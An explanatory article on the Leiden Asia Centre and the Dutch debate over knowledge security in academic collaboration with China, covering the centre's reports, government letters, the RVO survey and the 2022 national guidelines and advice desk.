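# The Leiden Asia Centre and the Dutch debate over knowledge security

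## The centre, and why Dutch research ties with China became a security question

The Leiden Asia Centre is a Dutch research centre on contemporary Asia, affiliated with Leiden University but legally a separate foundation. Between 2017 and 2022 it ran a project on academic collaboration between Europe and China. During those years the Dutch government, Parliament and universities came to see such collaboration as partly a matter of national security. The Dutch term for this concern is *kennisveiligheid*, or knowledge security. Much of the debate has been about whether universities should judge the risks case by case or the state should do so through rules and checks on individual researchers. The debate was already under way in 2018 and was still going in June 2026, when the cabinet dropped a plan for broad screening. The centre publishes research and advice but has no formal powers over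 policy.

### The centre and its people

The centre grew out of the Modern East Asia Research Centre, a foundation that received a grant from the Vaes-Elias Fund through the Leiden University Fund in 2014. According to the Leiden Asia Centre's own history, the foundation's board and directors used the money to change its name and governing structure. The new centre opened on 27 January 2016. Frank Pieke, a professor of modern China studies and the first executive director, explained in Leiden University's announcement of the opening, *Leiden strengthens expertise on Asia* (2016), that the centre would apply academic knowledge to questions from partners outside the university. His co-directors were Remco Breuker, a Korea specialist, and Kasia Cwiertka, a Japan specialist.

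The Vaes-Elias money still pays for a large part of the work, and subsidies, grants and donations cover the rest. Ministries, companies, NGOs and media organisations help the centre choose its themes and word its research questions, but the centre remains responsible for the research. *Changing Perspectives Towards Conditions for Sustainable EU-China Academic Collaboration* (Cai, 2025) describes the centre as independent. This is fair as a description of its legal position, but some of the bodies it advises have also been its clients. The AWTI, the government's advisory council for science, technology and innovation, commissioned the last report in the series on research ties, as Leiden Asia Centre's *Strengthening Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education and Research* records.

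Three people did most of the work on that series. Ingrid d'Hooghe, a sinologist who spent seven years in Beijing and Shanghai, co-wrote the reports of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. Jonas Lammertink co-wrote the last three with her. Pieke co-wrote the 2018 report, and from 2018 to 2020 he directed MERICS, a China institute in Berlin, according to the Leiden Asia Centre's *Frank Pieke*.

The centre's influence is harder to trace because d'Hooghe also worked for the Clingendael Institute, a think tank on international relations in The Hague. She wrote Clingendael's 2020 report on Chinese influence in Dutch education, which prompted parliamentary questions, and in August 2022 the institute announced that she would lead its China Centre (Clingendael, 2022). When a minister cites her Clingendael report, the Leiden centre gets no credit, although she was writing for both.

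The centre is still active. Leiden Asia Centre's *Governance & Management* lists Floris Harm as executive director. Florian Schneider, who replaced the three founding directors in November 2018, sits on the board with him. A former Dutch ambassador to China chairs the supervisory board, where the dean of Leiden's humanities faculty and the chair of the Leiden University Fund hold seats by virtue of their posts. *LAC Anniversary Symposium* announces a symposium in The Hague on 1 October 2026 to mark the centre's tenth anniversary. The project on research ties is now labelled "finished", and none of the active projects the centre listed in 2026 deals specifically with knowledge security. The closest is the China Knowledge Network, which has connected China specialists with government departments since 2021.

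### What knowledge security means

The working definition of knowledge security comes from a letter that three members of the cabinet sent to Parliament on 27 November 2020. It covers preventing unwanted transfer of knowledge, countering foreign influence on higher education and research, and weighing the ethics of a collaboration. Officials and researchers found the term hard to define. *Dreams Lab* (2022), a journal article on how the policy came about, reports that when people inside and outside government were asked what it meant, many simply pointed to the letter.

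TU Delft, the country's largest technical university, is the standard example of unwanted knowledge transfer. At least 29 doctoral candidates and guest researchers from China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese army, gained research experience there, according to Delta's *Chinese scientists at TU Delft target military knowledge*. They worked on radar, quantum computing, satellite navigation and war simulation, Ad Valvas reported. These are dual-use fields, with both civilian and military applications. Delta's journalists thought the fear that the army would benefit from this knowledge was well grounded. But a list of names and subjects is only evidence that the army had an opportunity to use the research, not of what it later did with it.

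Influence is often harder to see, because it can work without an order from anyone. In January 2019 a Dutch television programme described an event sponsored by the Confucius Institute Groningen, one of the language and culture centres that the Chinese government runs abroad. The event's Dutch organisers had dropped an item about the press in China to avoid possible trouble with the sponsor. *Hoger onderwijs- en onderzoekssamenwerking tussen Nederland en China* (d'Hooghe and Lammertink, 2019) cites this as self-censorship. Clingendael's 2020 report concluded that Chinese political influence in Dutch higher education and research works mainly by encouraging self-censorship, but it found no sign of political influence by the two Confucius Institutes then operating in the Netherlands. The Groningen case therefore fits the definition only if "influence" includes what people do to avoid displeasing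 a sponsor.

The ethical part of the definition owes much to Dreams Lab, an artificial intelligence project at the University of Amsterdam (UvA) and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). In May 2020 the two universities signed a four-year, 3.5-million-euro agreement with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to research better search engines. The professors in charge had consulted two ministries and received briefings from the intelligence service and the national counterterrorism coordinator, and the contract covered freedom of publication and data storage. Critics still objected, pointing to allegations that Huawei had helped the Chinese state repress the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in Xinjiang. They feared that the technology could end up in surveillance systems, and that the partnership would in any case lend the company respectability. By October, thirty Dutch scientists had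 signed a public letter calling for an ethical review.

A researcher at the centre interviewed for *Dreams Lab* also worried more about human rights than about lost knowledge, since Chinese research on AI was already advanced. A security check on the technology can find no problems and still leave the ethical question unresolved.

### Who decides

Dutch universities choose their own partners, staff and doctoral candidates, and the law protects both academic freedom and institutional autonomy. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science makes policy for the sector, but in 2019 it had few means of keeping a particular researcher out. That January, education minister Ingrid van Engelshoven told MPs that no Dutch law allowed universities to refuse people on the basis of nationality, except for a rule based on United Nations sanctions against North Korea (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door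 de leden der Kamer*, 2019).

That rule applies only to a listed set of fields with a risk of weapons proliferation. Students and researchers of every nationality need an exemption to enter them. The government had also tightened supervision of fields relevant to Iran's ballistic missile programme. A third instrument was export control. Under the European dual-use regulation, universities need a licence to export controlled technology, which can include knowledge. D'Hooghe and Lammertink noted that universities hardly ever applied for such a licence.

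The visa procedure also left most of the checking to the universities. The university collects a student's documents and declares that the student meets the conditions, and the immigration service relies on that declaration. The immigration service itself checks for dangers to public order and passes any suspicion about national security to the intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD. The AIVD investigates people and organisations that may threaten national security or the democratic order, and the MIVD, its military counterpart, looks at espionage against the armed forces and the defence industry. Neither discloses what it currently knows. The education ministry later told the Tweede Kamer that both also help shape knowledge security policy, together with the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security.

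From late 2018, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament, often questioned ministers and demanded new policy, though the chamber has no say over individual appointments or contracts.

### How concern grew in 2018 and 2019

In October 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published a study of the Chinese military's collaboration with foreign universities. On 12 November four MPs from the right-wing Party for Freedom asked the government about newspaper reports that the Chinese army was sending large numbers of researchers to Western universities, including TU Delft. They also asked whether it would bar Chinese students and researchers from universities that worked on dual-use technology. The centre published its first report on the risks of collaboration the same month.

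Van Engelshoven wrote in her reply of 2 January 2019 that universities have the primary duty to be alert to doubtful motives, because they check whether students meet the conditions. The government would defend this position for years. She had pressed the sector's associations for more awareness, and the government was looking at whether existing policy was enough.

Official language about China became sharper in spring 2019. In March the European Commission called China a "systemic rival" as well as a partner and competitor, and on 2 April the AIVD published its annual report for 2018. According to d'Hooghe and Lammertink's summary, the service reported theft of research findings within legitimate partnerships, covert political influence through educational institutions among other channels, and too little awareness of security at those institutions. Unlike the warning about army researchers,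 this one concerned partnerships that had nothing visibly wrong with them.

On 15 May foreign minister Stef Blok presented the cabinet's China policy paper, *Nederland-China: een nieuwe balans* ("a new balance"). The cabinet wanted research collaboration to continue, but it also raised the risk of unwanted transfer of knowledge that mattered to the Dutch economy or could serve military purposes or activities contrary to Dutch values. Blok announced a larger diplomatic network in China, a knowledge network of China experts, and a task force to raise awareness among companies, universities and municipalities. The cabinet continued to leave decisions about collaboration to Dutch parties, trusting them to balance opportunities against risks.

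On 23 June, the public television programme Nieuwsuur reported that it had used public sources alone to identify more than 20 Chinese scientists who had graduated from a military university and gone on to take a doctorate at TU Delft. The programme pointed to dual-use work such as models for war simulation and algorithms for analysing and influencing social media users. Many of the scientists had not studied overtly military subjects, according to NL Times' *Engineers trained by Chinese military not monitored while at Dutch universities*.

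D'Hooghe and Lammertink write that the broadcast led to parliamentary questions, but both sets they cite are older than the broadcast. The Party for Freedom asked the first in November 2018. Two Christian Democrat MPs submitted the second on 23 May 2019, after a press report that universities were taking the risk of espionage for granted, according to the Tweede Kamer's other *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2019). MPs were therefore asking about the issue before Nieuwsuur added names and numbers.

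The broadcast also made the disagreement about responsibility public. Rob Mudde, vice-rector of TU Delft, told the programme that universities inevitably select people on scientific quality and do not research their political background in depth. He said they could stay alert, but if the government wanted limits for reasons of its own, it should state them clearly and "take back the responsibility". Van Engelshoven answered that she was considering research into a wider scheme, covering risk countries and sensitive fields, to give institutions a clearer framework. This partly met Mudde's demand, but on 8 July she still told MPs that vetting was primarily a matter for the institutions.

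Each side had a point. Only the state has intelligence services, and *Dreams Lab* later reported the view of people outside government that universities lacked the capacity, means and expertise to assess the risks thoroughly. Interviewees from the universities' association VSNU thought it unjust that government confronted universities with geostrategic and security problems that were politicians' responsibility. A VU interviewee added that years of government policy had pushed universities towards corporate funding, whichever country the company came from. On the other hand, letting a ministry decide who may work in a laboratory reduces the autonomy that universities want to keep, and academics themselves disagreed about how much government involvement they could accept. The government kept to its position, and in July 2022 the minister again told the Tweede Kamer that responsibility lay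 primarily with the institutions, in order to protect academic freedom and autonomy.

### How large the ties were

Nobody in the Dutch government had a good count of the collaborations at issue, so the education ministry asked the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) for a quick scan of six universities: Delft, Eindhoven, Twente, Wageningen, Rotterdam and Groningen. The result was RVO's *Verkenning wetenschappelijke samenwerking Nederlandse en Chinese kennisinstellingen* (2020). Van Engelshoven sent it to Parliament that December with a covering letter, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Tweede Kamer, 2020).

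| What RVO counted at the six universities | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese students, 2010 | 1,170 |
| Chinese students, 2019 | 2,155 |
| Chinese doctoral candidates, 2019 (four universities only) | just over 800 |
| Memoranda of understanding with Chinese parties | 183 |
| Memoranda with a link to Made in China 2025 and possible risks | just over 30 |
| Memoranda judged risky among those with institutions on the China Defence Universities Tracker | about 10 |

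The number of Chinese students rose by 84 per cent in nine years, but the number of other foreign students rose faster. The Chinese share of international students fell at five of the six universities. Wageningen, which specialises in agriculture and food, was the exception.

The memoranda of understanding, which set out the subjects of a collaboration without legally binding the parties, provide more information about risk. RVO first checked the 183 memoranda against Made in China 2025, Beijing's programme to bring ten technological sectors up to world-leading level. The concern here was mainly economic, that the Netherlands would lose its lead in innovation. About half of the memoranda related to the programme involved new information technology. To assess military risk, RVO used the China Defence Universities Tracker, ASPI's public database of Chinese institutions and their military links.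 The two counts measure different things and may overlap, so their sum of 40 is not a reliable total of risky agreements.

RVO was just as concerned about how the agreements were made. Professors and researchers usually started them, and the checks before signing were legal rather than strategic and took place below the executive board. A university's leadership could therefore be unaware of a sensitive partnership in one of its own departments, which is a problem for a policy that relies on universities to weigh the risks themselves.

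RVO called the survey a snapshot. The survey's risk labels were experts' first estimates, not findings that knowledge had leaked. RVO chose the six universities with the Made in China 2025 sectors in mind, so they are not representative of the whole country. The UvA and the VU were not among them, and the survey would have missed Dreams Lab. RVO recommended separate research into joint laboratories and public-private partnerships that are not based on a memorandum.

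The figures for doctoral candidates, the group at the centre of the Delft affair, are the weakest. The Netherlands had no national register of doctoral students, universities defined and recorded them differently, and two of the six supplied no figures for Chinese candidates. Students on grants from the China Scholarship Council (CSC), a Chinese state body, were especially hard to find because they have no employment contract with the university. The universities were studying a national registration system, but Van Engelshoven told the Tweede Kamer that it would not record nationality or country of origin, partly because of privacy law. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Universities turn down PhD candidates with scholarship from China more frequently* (2023), the newspaper Trouw that year put the number of CSC-funded doctoral candidates in the country at around 2,000, including 242 in Delft,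 after interviews with twelve universities. Trouw's figure is much higher than RVO's 800, but the two cover different universities and different groups of students, so they do not show a trend.

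## What the centre found and advised, and who cited it

While RVO counted students and memoranda, the centre's researchers mostly read policy documents and talked to people at universities, funding bodies and ministries to find out what Europe gained from working with China and who set the terms. Their argument barely changed between 2018 and 2021. They held that collaboration was worthwhile and should continue, but that China planned it strategically while European partners often did not. They also argued that universities could not correct this without more knowledge of China and support from the state.

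### The first report and the Dutch update

D'Hooghe, Annemarie Montulet, Marijn de Wolff and Pieke wrote the centre's first report on the risks, *Assessing Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education and Research* (November 2018). They mapped how Europeans weighed the benefits of working with China against the risks. They concluded that European institutions benefited but were often not aware enough of the risks, which included unbalanced partnerships, infringements of academic freedom, weak data management, espionage, political influence and loss of intellectual property. They also found that China often set the agenda and that the European side lacked a clear one of its own.

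D'Hooghe and Lammertink summarised their advice a year later, which was to keep collaborating with China but move "beyond naivety". They said institutions should know their own agenda, assess the risks properly, commit resources comparable to their partner's and study the Chinese university system. They also wanted national or European protocols to limit the risks, but still wanted Europe to keep attracting Chinese talent and to send more of its own people abroad.

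The September 2019 update, ten pages in Dutch, reviewed the situation in the Netherlands. Awareness of the risks had grown modestly among executive boards and the staff of university China desks, but many researchers still took them too lightly. Those who did know about the risks had little guidance, because most universities had no rules on what was allowed or what to do when something went wrong. D'Hooghe and Lammertink also pointed out that the policy asked a lot of individual researchers, who were supposed to give up attractive projects when nobody could say how large or serious the danger was.

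Some universities had begun to brief staff before trips to China, lend them secure phones and laptops, or work with the AIVD, but others had hardly started. The government's efforts were also uneven. The foreign ministry had brought universities and officials together to work towards joint agreements, but those talks seemed to have stalled after February 2019. The education ministry planned to post an education attaché in Beijing again, while the Dutch education support office there was about to close.

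The centre's evidence on academic freedom came from publishing. The Dutch publisher Brill cut ties with a Chinese partner in April 2019 after the partner removed a whole article, on satire about the Communist Party, from a journal without consultation. A Chinese importer stopped taking 83 of the 1,466 journals that Taylor & Francis sold to Chinese libraries, and all 83 were in the social sciences and humanities. These cases show that Chinese censorship reached European publishers. They are little evidence of how free a Dutch engineer is in a joint project, and the importer dropped no journals in the natural sciences or medicine.

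The update's most concrete proposal was a China support desk, modelled on the one RVO ran for businesses. Institutions could ask it about Chinese partners, promising fields, forms of collaboration, funding and their own knowledge security. Most of these topics concern expanding or improving work with China, and only the last is directly about protection. The update also called for checklists on subjects such as intellectual property and data management, seminars, a collection of good practices and a more regular dialogue between government and universities. It warned that without active government support there was a considerable chance that the aims of the cabinet's China paper would not be met.

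### Comparing guidelines in 2020

The next report, *Towards Sustainable Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education and Research* (D'Hooghe and Lammertink, 2020), focused on solutions. It covered eight European countries and drew mostly on documents, along with 32 interviews with scholars and policy officers. D'Hooghe and Lammertink chose the countries partly for access to information and called the result a snapshot.

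They also discussed their recommendations with 33 people from Dutch institutions and the government before publishing, which makes the report's influence harder to trace. When one of its recommendations resembles later Dutch policy, officials may have taken it from the authors, or the authors may have picked it up from officials.

The case for taking China seriously as a partner rested largely on its spending and planning. China invested about 242 billion euros in research and development in 2018, second only to the United States, and directed research towards the sectors in its industrial plans. European budgets were under pressure, so the authors saw a risk that Europe would come to depend on Chinese talent and money. They also cited a Swedish-Chinese project that had produced dozens of patents for the Chinese participants and few or none for the Swedes. That example came from an interview,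 and one project cannot show how common such an imbalance is.

The report mainly compares five sets of guidelines. The Dutch set was the *Checklist for Collaboration with Chinese Universities and Other Research Institutions*, which the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, drew up at the government's request and published in January 2019. HCSS based it on the findings of the Leiden Asia Centre's 2018 report.

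| Guidelines | Written by | Pages | Scope | Guidance, in the authors' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Association of universities | 19 | China | Relatively detailed and practical |
| Dutch | Think tank, for the government | 18 | China | General |
| British | Association of universities, at the education ministry's request | 62 | Country-neutral | Very detailed and practical |
| Swedish | National research organisation | 16 | Country-neutral | Raises awareness, not very practical |
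| Australian | Government and universities together | 47 | Country-neutral | Very detailed and practical |

D'Hooghe and Lammertink preferred the British and Australian guidelines, which came with case studies, scenarios and links to government tools. They were less enthusiastic about the checklist, although it drew on the centre's own work. It left open who was responsible for carrying it out, and nobody had planned to update it. It was also the only one of the five that gave little attention to the use of civilian technology for military purposes or repression, a strange gap given that MPs had been asking about Chinese army researchers since November 2018. The authors themselves reported in 2019 that some universities had put the checklist on their websites and others had decided against it.

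Many interviewees said they most needed a practical roadmap and help understanding the Chinese academic system. The centre therefore recommended guidelines that assign responsibilities, fit particular fields of research and are proportionate to the risk. It advised the government to speak with a single voice, and the universities to do the same, perhaps through a joint national coordinating body. It wanted the rules to apply to any country, with a supplement for problems specific to China.

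They also proposed "green listing", or identifying areas where Europeans can safely work with Chinese partners. A green list would give researchers some confidence, which the existing guidelines did little to provide. But a list of fields would not settle every case. The critics of Dreams Lab, for example, objected to Huawei as a partner at least as much as to research on search engines.

The 2020 report by d'Hooghe and Lammertink used "knowledge security" more narrowly than the cabinet did a month later. In the report, the term meant protection against unwanted transfer, espionage, cyberattacks and infringement of intellectual property. The report put academic freedom, ethics and political influence under "academic integrity", and treated a lack of reciprocity as a separate problem. The cabinet also included influence and ethics in knowledge security, and the centre adopted the government's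 definition in 2022.

### Red lines and green lists

On 14 October 2021 the education committee of the Tweede Kamer held a round table on scientific collaboration with unfree countries. D'Hooghe gave the MPs a two-page version of the argument, *Wetenschappelijke samenwerking met onvrije landen* (2021), signed on behalf of both Clingendael and the centre.

She began with what the Netherlands stood to gain. China had research money, a large pool of young scientists, expensive equipment and big datasets. Its research equalled or surpassed Europe's in parts of artificial intelligence and medicine. Factories for goods such as batteries and semiconductors were close to the laboratories, which helped turn findings into products quickly. She set these benefits against the risks from the 2020 report, and referred MPs to cases in Europe, including the Netherlands, as evidence that the risks were real.

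D'Hooghe also noted that China wanted to become independent of other countries in science and technology. She concluded that the Netherlands should still look for collaboration that benefited both sides, and should decide in which fields it wanted to work with China.

She thought the government should identify "red lines" in scientific collaboration and join European efforts at green listing, but she did not say where the red lines should run. Institutions would still make their own assessments of collaborations that fell between the red lines and the green lists. They would also build the capacity to investigate partners together, possibly through a national information desk. The cabinet had already announced such a desk in November 2020.

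The paper does not cover screening, although the cabinet had said in the same letter that it was preparing a binding framework for people in sensitive fields. From 2018 to 2021, the centre never recommended that the state screen individual researchers. It wanted the government to do more, but mainly by informing and supporting institutions and marking limits.

### What ministers credited the centre with

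The Dutch government (2020) mentioned the centre twice in its letter of 27 November 2020, which defined knowledge security. It wrote that centres of expertise such as the Leiden Asia Centre helped to raise awareness through seminars and research reports, and that HCSS had published the checklist in collaboration with the centre. In both places the government was describing what already existed, and it did not take up a particular finding or recommendation.

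On 18 December the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2020) repeated the sentence about awareness almost word for word in its letter on China. It counted the centre among the sector's own initiatives.

MPs used the centre's work in questions to the education minister on 30 October 2020, a day after the newspaper Financieele Dagblad published two articles about university ties with China. In one question, they cited the centre's conclusion that universities gave little insight into their Chinese partnerships and lacked transparency and trust in one another. In another, they raised a suggestion by d'Hooghe, whom they called a China expert at the centre, to supplement the existing guidelines with "China rules". These would set conditions and limits for collaboration with countries that do not share Dutch values.

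Van Engelshoven (2020) answered both on 18 December without adopting either. On transparency, she agreed that executive boards should have a full view of their international partnerships and pointed to the survey she had ordered from RVO. On the China rules, she replied that the cabinet had deliberately chosen a country-neutral approach. D'Hooghe and Lammertink had also argued for a country-neutral framework that autumn but, unlike her, wanted a part about China attached to it.

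The most practical influence of the centre's work appears in the same answers, though they do not name the centre. Van Engelshoven told MPs that some universities used the HCSS checklist and that institutions could use it to weigh a collaboration. The findings of 2018 had gone into that checklist, which a minister was now recommending to universities. Each of these steps is documented, which is not true of most of the similarities between the centre's advice and Dutch policy.

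The foreign examples in the November letter are one such similarity. The cabinet listed guidelines from Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Canada. D'Hooghe and Lammertink had compared the first four a month earlier, but the cabinet did not cite their comparison. The guidelines were public, so officials could have found them without help from Leiden.

### The route through Clingendael

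Both letters name two studies as inputs to policy, RVO's survey and Clingendael's report of June 2020, which the education ministry had also commissioned. The Clingendael report, *China's invloed op onderwijs in Nederland* (D'Hooghe and Dekker 2020), cited the centre's 2018 and 2019 reports in its introduction as sources for the concerns about Chinese ties, so the centre's work reached the cabinet indirectly.

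In this case the minister responded to specific advice. She endorsed the study's conclusions on protecting academic freedom and wrote that the cabinet also believed awareness of the risks had to grow. According to the ministry, officials also used the study when they discussed knowledge security with institutions. But the study dealt only with political influence, so it does not explain how the cabinet arrived at its measures against unwanted transfer of technology.

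The Clingendael study acknowledged that its evidence was limited. It relied on written sources and confidential interviews, the subject was sensitive, and not everyone felt free to speak. The study presented its results only as an indication, but predicted that repeated and broader research would produce a more worrying picture.

Four parties questioned the study in a written exchange that the Tweede Kamer (2020) published that December. The Christian Democrats (CDA) were the most critical. They were disappointed that the minister saw no reason for firm intervention, although the researchers had said policy was now really needed. They also objected that the study did not substantiate its finding of no influence in secondary schools. The liberal VVD doubted interviewees' claim that the Chinese staff of Confucius Institutes knew the Dutch academic climate and so understood that they had better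 not attempt political influence, and asked whether the minister found this convincing.

The researchers replied, through the minister, that their conversations with headteachers and teachers had produced no sign of influence or censorship. The CDA still had a point, because these teachers and heads worked at schools that cooperated with the institutes and had some interest in believing that nothing was wrong. Nine months earlier, d'Hooghe and Lammertink had also described the Chinese textbooks used at eleven such schools as an example of political influence. The two accounts can both be right, since slanted textbooks need not have affected the teaching. Teachers told the researchers that they checked material from China with extra care and presented political questions from all sides. However, neither study included classroom observation.

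GroenLinks, the green party, wanted systematic research into China's role in education and backed the universities' request for a national plan. All this criticism came from people who thought the findings called for more action. But in the centre's 2020 report, d'Hooghe and Lammertink recorded that many scholars feared new rules would make research less open and procedures slow, and that some worried guidelines would encourage discrimination. These scholars were objecting to new rules in general, not to the centre's proposals.

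### A commission from the government's advisers

The centre contributed most directly to policy advice in 2022, when the national guidelines and the advice desk were already in place. The AWTI wanted to know how other countries handled knowledge security. In *How National Governments and Research Institutions Safeguard Knowledge Development*, d'Hooghe and Lammertink (2022) did a quick scan of 13 countries and then compared nine: Australia, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They worked mainly from documents, but also contacted 14 researchers, 15 policymakers and five Dutch officials abroad.

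The centre judged that an approach works better when its measures fit together and are practical, when the parties coordinate, and when government supports universities' own initiatives. It also advised against treating international collaboration as primarily a security matter. It found that the Australian university sector had helped write guidelines partly for a reason Dutch universities would recognise, to convince the government that it could create the necessary tools itself without depending solely on legislation.

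Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven's technical university, reported in *How do other countries combat scientific espionage?* that no country had yet evaluated its measures. D'Hooghe and Lammertink therefore based the study's judgements about effectiveness largely on the views of people involved and on their own reading. They said they could draw only cautious and general conclusions.

The council (AWTI) published its own advice, *Knowledge in conflict*, on 29 November 2022. It called for a learning approach, with attention to nuance and more awareness-raising. Cursor reported that the council used the centre's study to argue for awareness and nuance, and warned against "extreme positions". The study also went to Parliament as an annex.

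The council's chair, Eppo Bruins, said on Nieuwsuur that the Netherlands had been naive. Until recently, he said, anyone willing to work with China could raise hundreds of thousands in research funding with hardly any conditions. The centre had used the word "naivety" in 2018, but Bruins could have called the country naive without having read the report.

University news sites reported on the study itself rather than asking one of its researchers for a comment. U-Today, at the University of Twente, opened its article with the same sentence as Cursor, so the two articles are probably one report. The centre's researchers also relied on journalists. D'Hooghe's paper for the round table refers MPs to the China dossier of the investigative site Follow the Money, and the 2019 update drew on Nieuwsuur. Outside the Netherlands, *Engaged, Not Married*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History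 of Science, mentions the 2020 report alongside German and Swedish guidelines, as an example of monitoring the field.

### The China Knowledge Network

Requests from Parliament also reach the centre through the China Knowledge Network, which involves the foreign ministry, Clingendael and the centre. In April 2023 the Tweede Kamer considered a motion by the MP Ruben Brekelmans that called for an investigation of Chinese intimidation and interference in the Dutch media and of the working conditions of Dutch correspondents in China. The network asked Susanne Kamerling and Ardi Bouwers, two researchers affiliated with the centre, to carry out a study, which appeared in 2024.

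The study was about journalism rather than research ties. Kamerling and Bouwers found that China's tactics ranged from propaganda to smear campaigns, identity fraud and the intimidation of journalists and their sources, and that newsrooms were often poorly prepared, according to Leiden University's *Dutch media insufficiently prepared for psychological intimidation by China*. They recommended protocols and mental support for correspondents, more knowledge of China in newsrooms, and cooperation between media. They also warned against stigmatising Dutch people of Chinese descent, which would only help the Chinese party-state. The study touches on universities by including researchers and Chinese students in the Netherlands among the people China tries to silence.

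The China Knowledge Network returned to the subject of academic collaboration in March 2025, with a report by Cai, a professor at the Education University of Hong Kong who had spent more than two decades at Tampere University in Finland. Cai also examined the conditions for collaboration from the Chinese side. The *Two-Pager*, a summary by the network's secretariat, reported that Chinese universities differed in how they saw those conditions. It called for a new balance between geopolitical tension and the need to tackle global problems together.

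## How the 2022 guidelines and the advice desk work

The guidelines and the advice desk both date from 31 January 2022, but the cabinet had announced them fourteen months earlier, in the letter that defined knowledge security. It left institutions to manage most of the risk and promised four measures to help them. Officials would talk to the institutions' boards. Ministries and the research sector would write guidelines together and make administrative agreements about security policy. An advice desk would answer questions about particular cases. The cabinet also planned binding checks on people in the most sensitive fields, and intended to consider how well self-regulation had worked when deciding how far those checks should go.

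Before the guidelines and advice desk were launched, the education ministry, the counterterrorism coordinator and the AIVD held talks with the boards of 14 universities, seven university medical centres, 19 research institutes and 12 universities of applied sciences, starting in the second half of 2020. On launch day, the ministry reported that board members generally considered the subject urgent (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2022). Awareness still varied across the sector, largely because some institutions faced smaller risks than others. The boards wanted clear rules from the government and a desk they could ask for advice.

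The agreements were vaguer than planned. In 2020 the cabinet had wanted them to address, among other things, a complete overview at each institution of its doctoral candidates and its contracts with foreign partners. In January 2022 it instead reported a schedule of regular meetings at which both sides had expressed their commitment. Universities and universities of applied sciences made firmer promises later that year, agreeing to apply the guidelines, analyse their risks and take part in an external review, according to a progress letter of 23 December from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2022).

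### Who wrote the guidelines, and for whom

Six organisations from the research sector and six parts of central government jointly wrote the *National knowledge security guidelines* (2022). The research organisations were the associations of universities, universities of applied sciences and university medical centres, the federation of applied research institutes, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and the research funder NWO. The government bodies were the ministries of education, economic affairs and foreign affairs, the counterterrorism coordinator and the two intelligence services. The guidelines are mainly for board members, but also for security coordinators, project managers and individual researchers.

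The 2022 guidelines are 56 pages long and cover topics from academic freedom to the danger of free USB sticks at conferences. Their motto is "open where possible, protected where necessary". The drafters warned that too many controls would bring bureaucracy and distrust, and could damage an institution's academic reputation.

### From a sensitive field to a signed contract

An institution first identifies which of its research fields involve knowledge that could harm national security or serve unethical ends if transferred, and makes a short risk analysis of each. The European list of dual-use technology helps, but parts of artificial intelligence, robotics and quantum technology can be sensitive without appearing on it. The institution also marks its "crown jewels", the sensitive fields in which it is an international leader. Technology can become more or less sensitive over time, so the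 institution needs to revise its own list regularly.

The guidelines do not list high-risk countries. To judge a country's risk, staff can consult the Dutch services' public threat assessments, a map of international sanctions, and rankings of academic freedom, democracy and the rule of law. A poor score calls for precautions but does not rule out working with an institution in that country.

The researcher or project manager then looks into the partner and the funder, mostly using open sources. Ties to the army or the defence industry are an obvious warning sign. Others are a lack of expertise in the subject, vague answers about how the partner will use the findings, and demands for unusual secrecy. A funder who offers a very large sum and asks for almost nothing in return is also suspicious. The drafters also worried about dependence, which can build up through a series of individually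 harmless projects, so they wanted every board to have a central overview of sensitive partnerships, foreign funding, foreign doctoral candidates and visiting researchers.

If the checks point to a security risk, the researcher brings in the security coordinator, and the institution's central board makes the final decision. One board member should be responsible for knowledge security, with an advisory team that includes experts on security, information security and international collaboration.

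The guidelines recommend that the contract name every party exactly and define the subject, so that the partner cannot move the project into a sensitive field halfway through. It should also settle who pays, who may use the data and which buildings or networks the partner may access. The guidelines recommend that Dutch law govern the contract and that it include a right to end the collaboration early. If the project involves dual-use technology, the end user should sign a statement promising only civilian use. According to the guidelines, some risks are too great for any contract, and in those cases the institution should decline.

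Many agreements renew automatically after the first term. For risky ones, the 2022 guidelines recommend a warning well before the renewal date, so that the institution has time to review the terms again.

### What is law and what is advice

Most of these steps are advice, but there are legal duties, mainly concerning export control and sanctions. Sending listed dual-use technology outside the European Union requires a licence, even by email or through a cloud service. Breaking the rules can lead to prosecution, and violating sanctions is a criminal offence.

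Export control does not cover fundamental research or technology that is already public. But the limit of fundamental research is often unclear, so the guidelines refer readers to technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 of how close a technology is to practical use. Levels 1 and 2 count as fundamental research. Levels 3 and 4 require case-by-case judgement, and from level 5 the export rules may apply. An institution that is unsure can ask the customs authority's Central Import and Export Office for a classification.

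It is less clear whether the organisational advice is binding. RVO's *National Contact Point for Knowledge Security*, the desk's public page, lists a responsible board member and an advisory team as requirements for all institutions since 2022, while the guidelines only recommend them. The page's stricter wording may reflect the sector's promise to apply the guidelines, but that promise did not make them law.

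A revised edition appeared in 2026. According to Ad Valvas' *Guideline* (2026), it leaves ultimate responsibility with the boards and acknowledges for the first time that security measures can harm openness and academic freedom. The 2022 text had come close to this acknowledgement by warning about excessive controls.

### What the desk does

RVO runs the front office, which receives all questions and answers the simple ones. Harder questions go to a back office with experts from the AIVD, the MIVD, the counterterrorism coordinator and the ministries of education, economic affairs, foreign affairs and agriculture. The government gives the institution a single joint answer.

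Anyone who works for a knowledge institution may ask the desk a question, but RVO recommends speaking to the institution's own coordinator first. *Weerbare wetenschap* (De Boer, de Moor and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation for the education ministry, found that almost all contact with the desk goes through these coordinators. Since 2023 the desk has run a "learning community" for them, with training, meetings and a closed online platform.

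When the risks are high, the desk can urgently advise an institution to reduce them or stay out of the collaboration, but its advice is not binding. At the launch, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf warned that the desk "isn't an oracle", as Erasmus Magazine's *New knowledge security service desk* (2022) reported. Simple questions were expected to take about three days.

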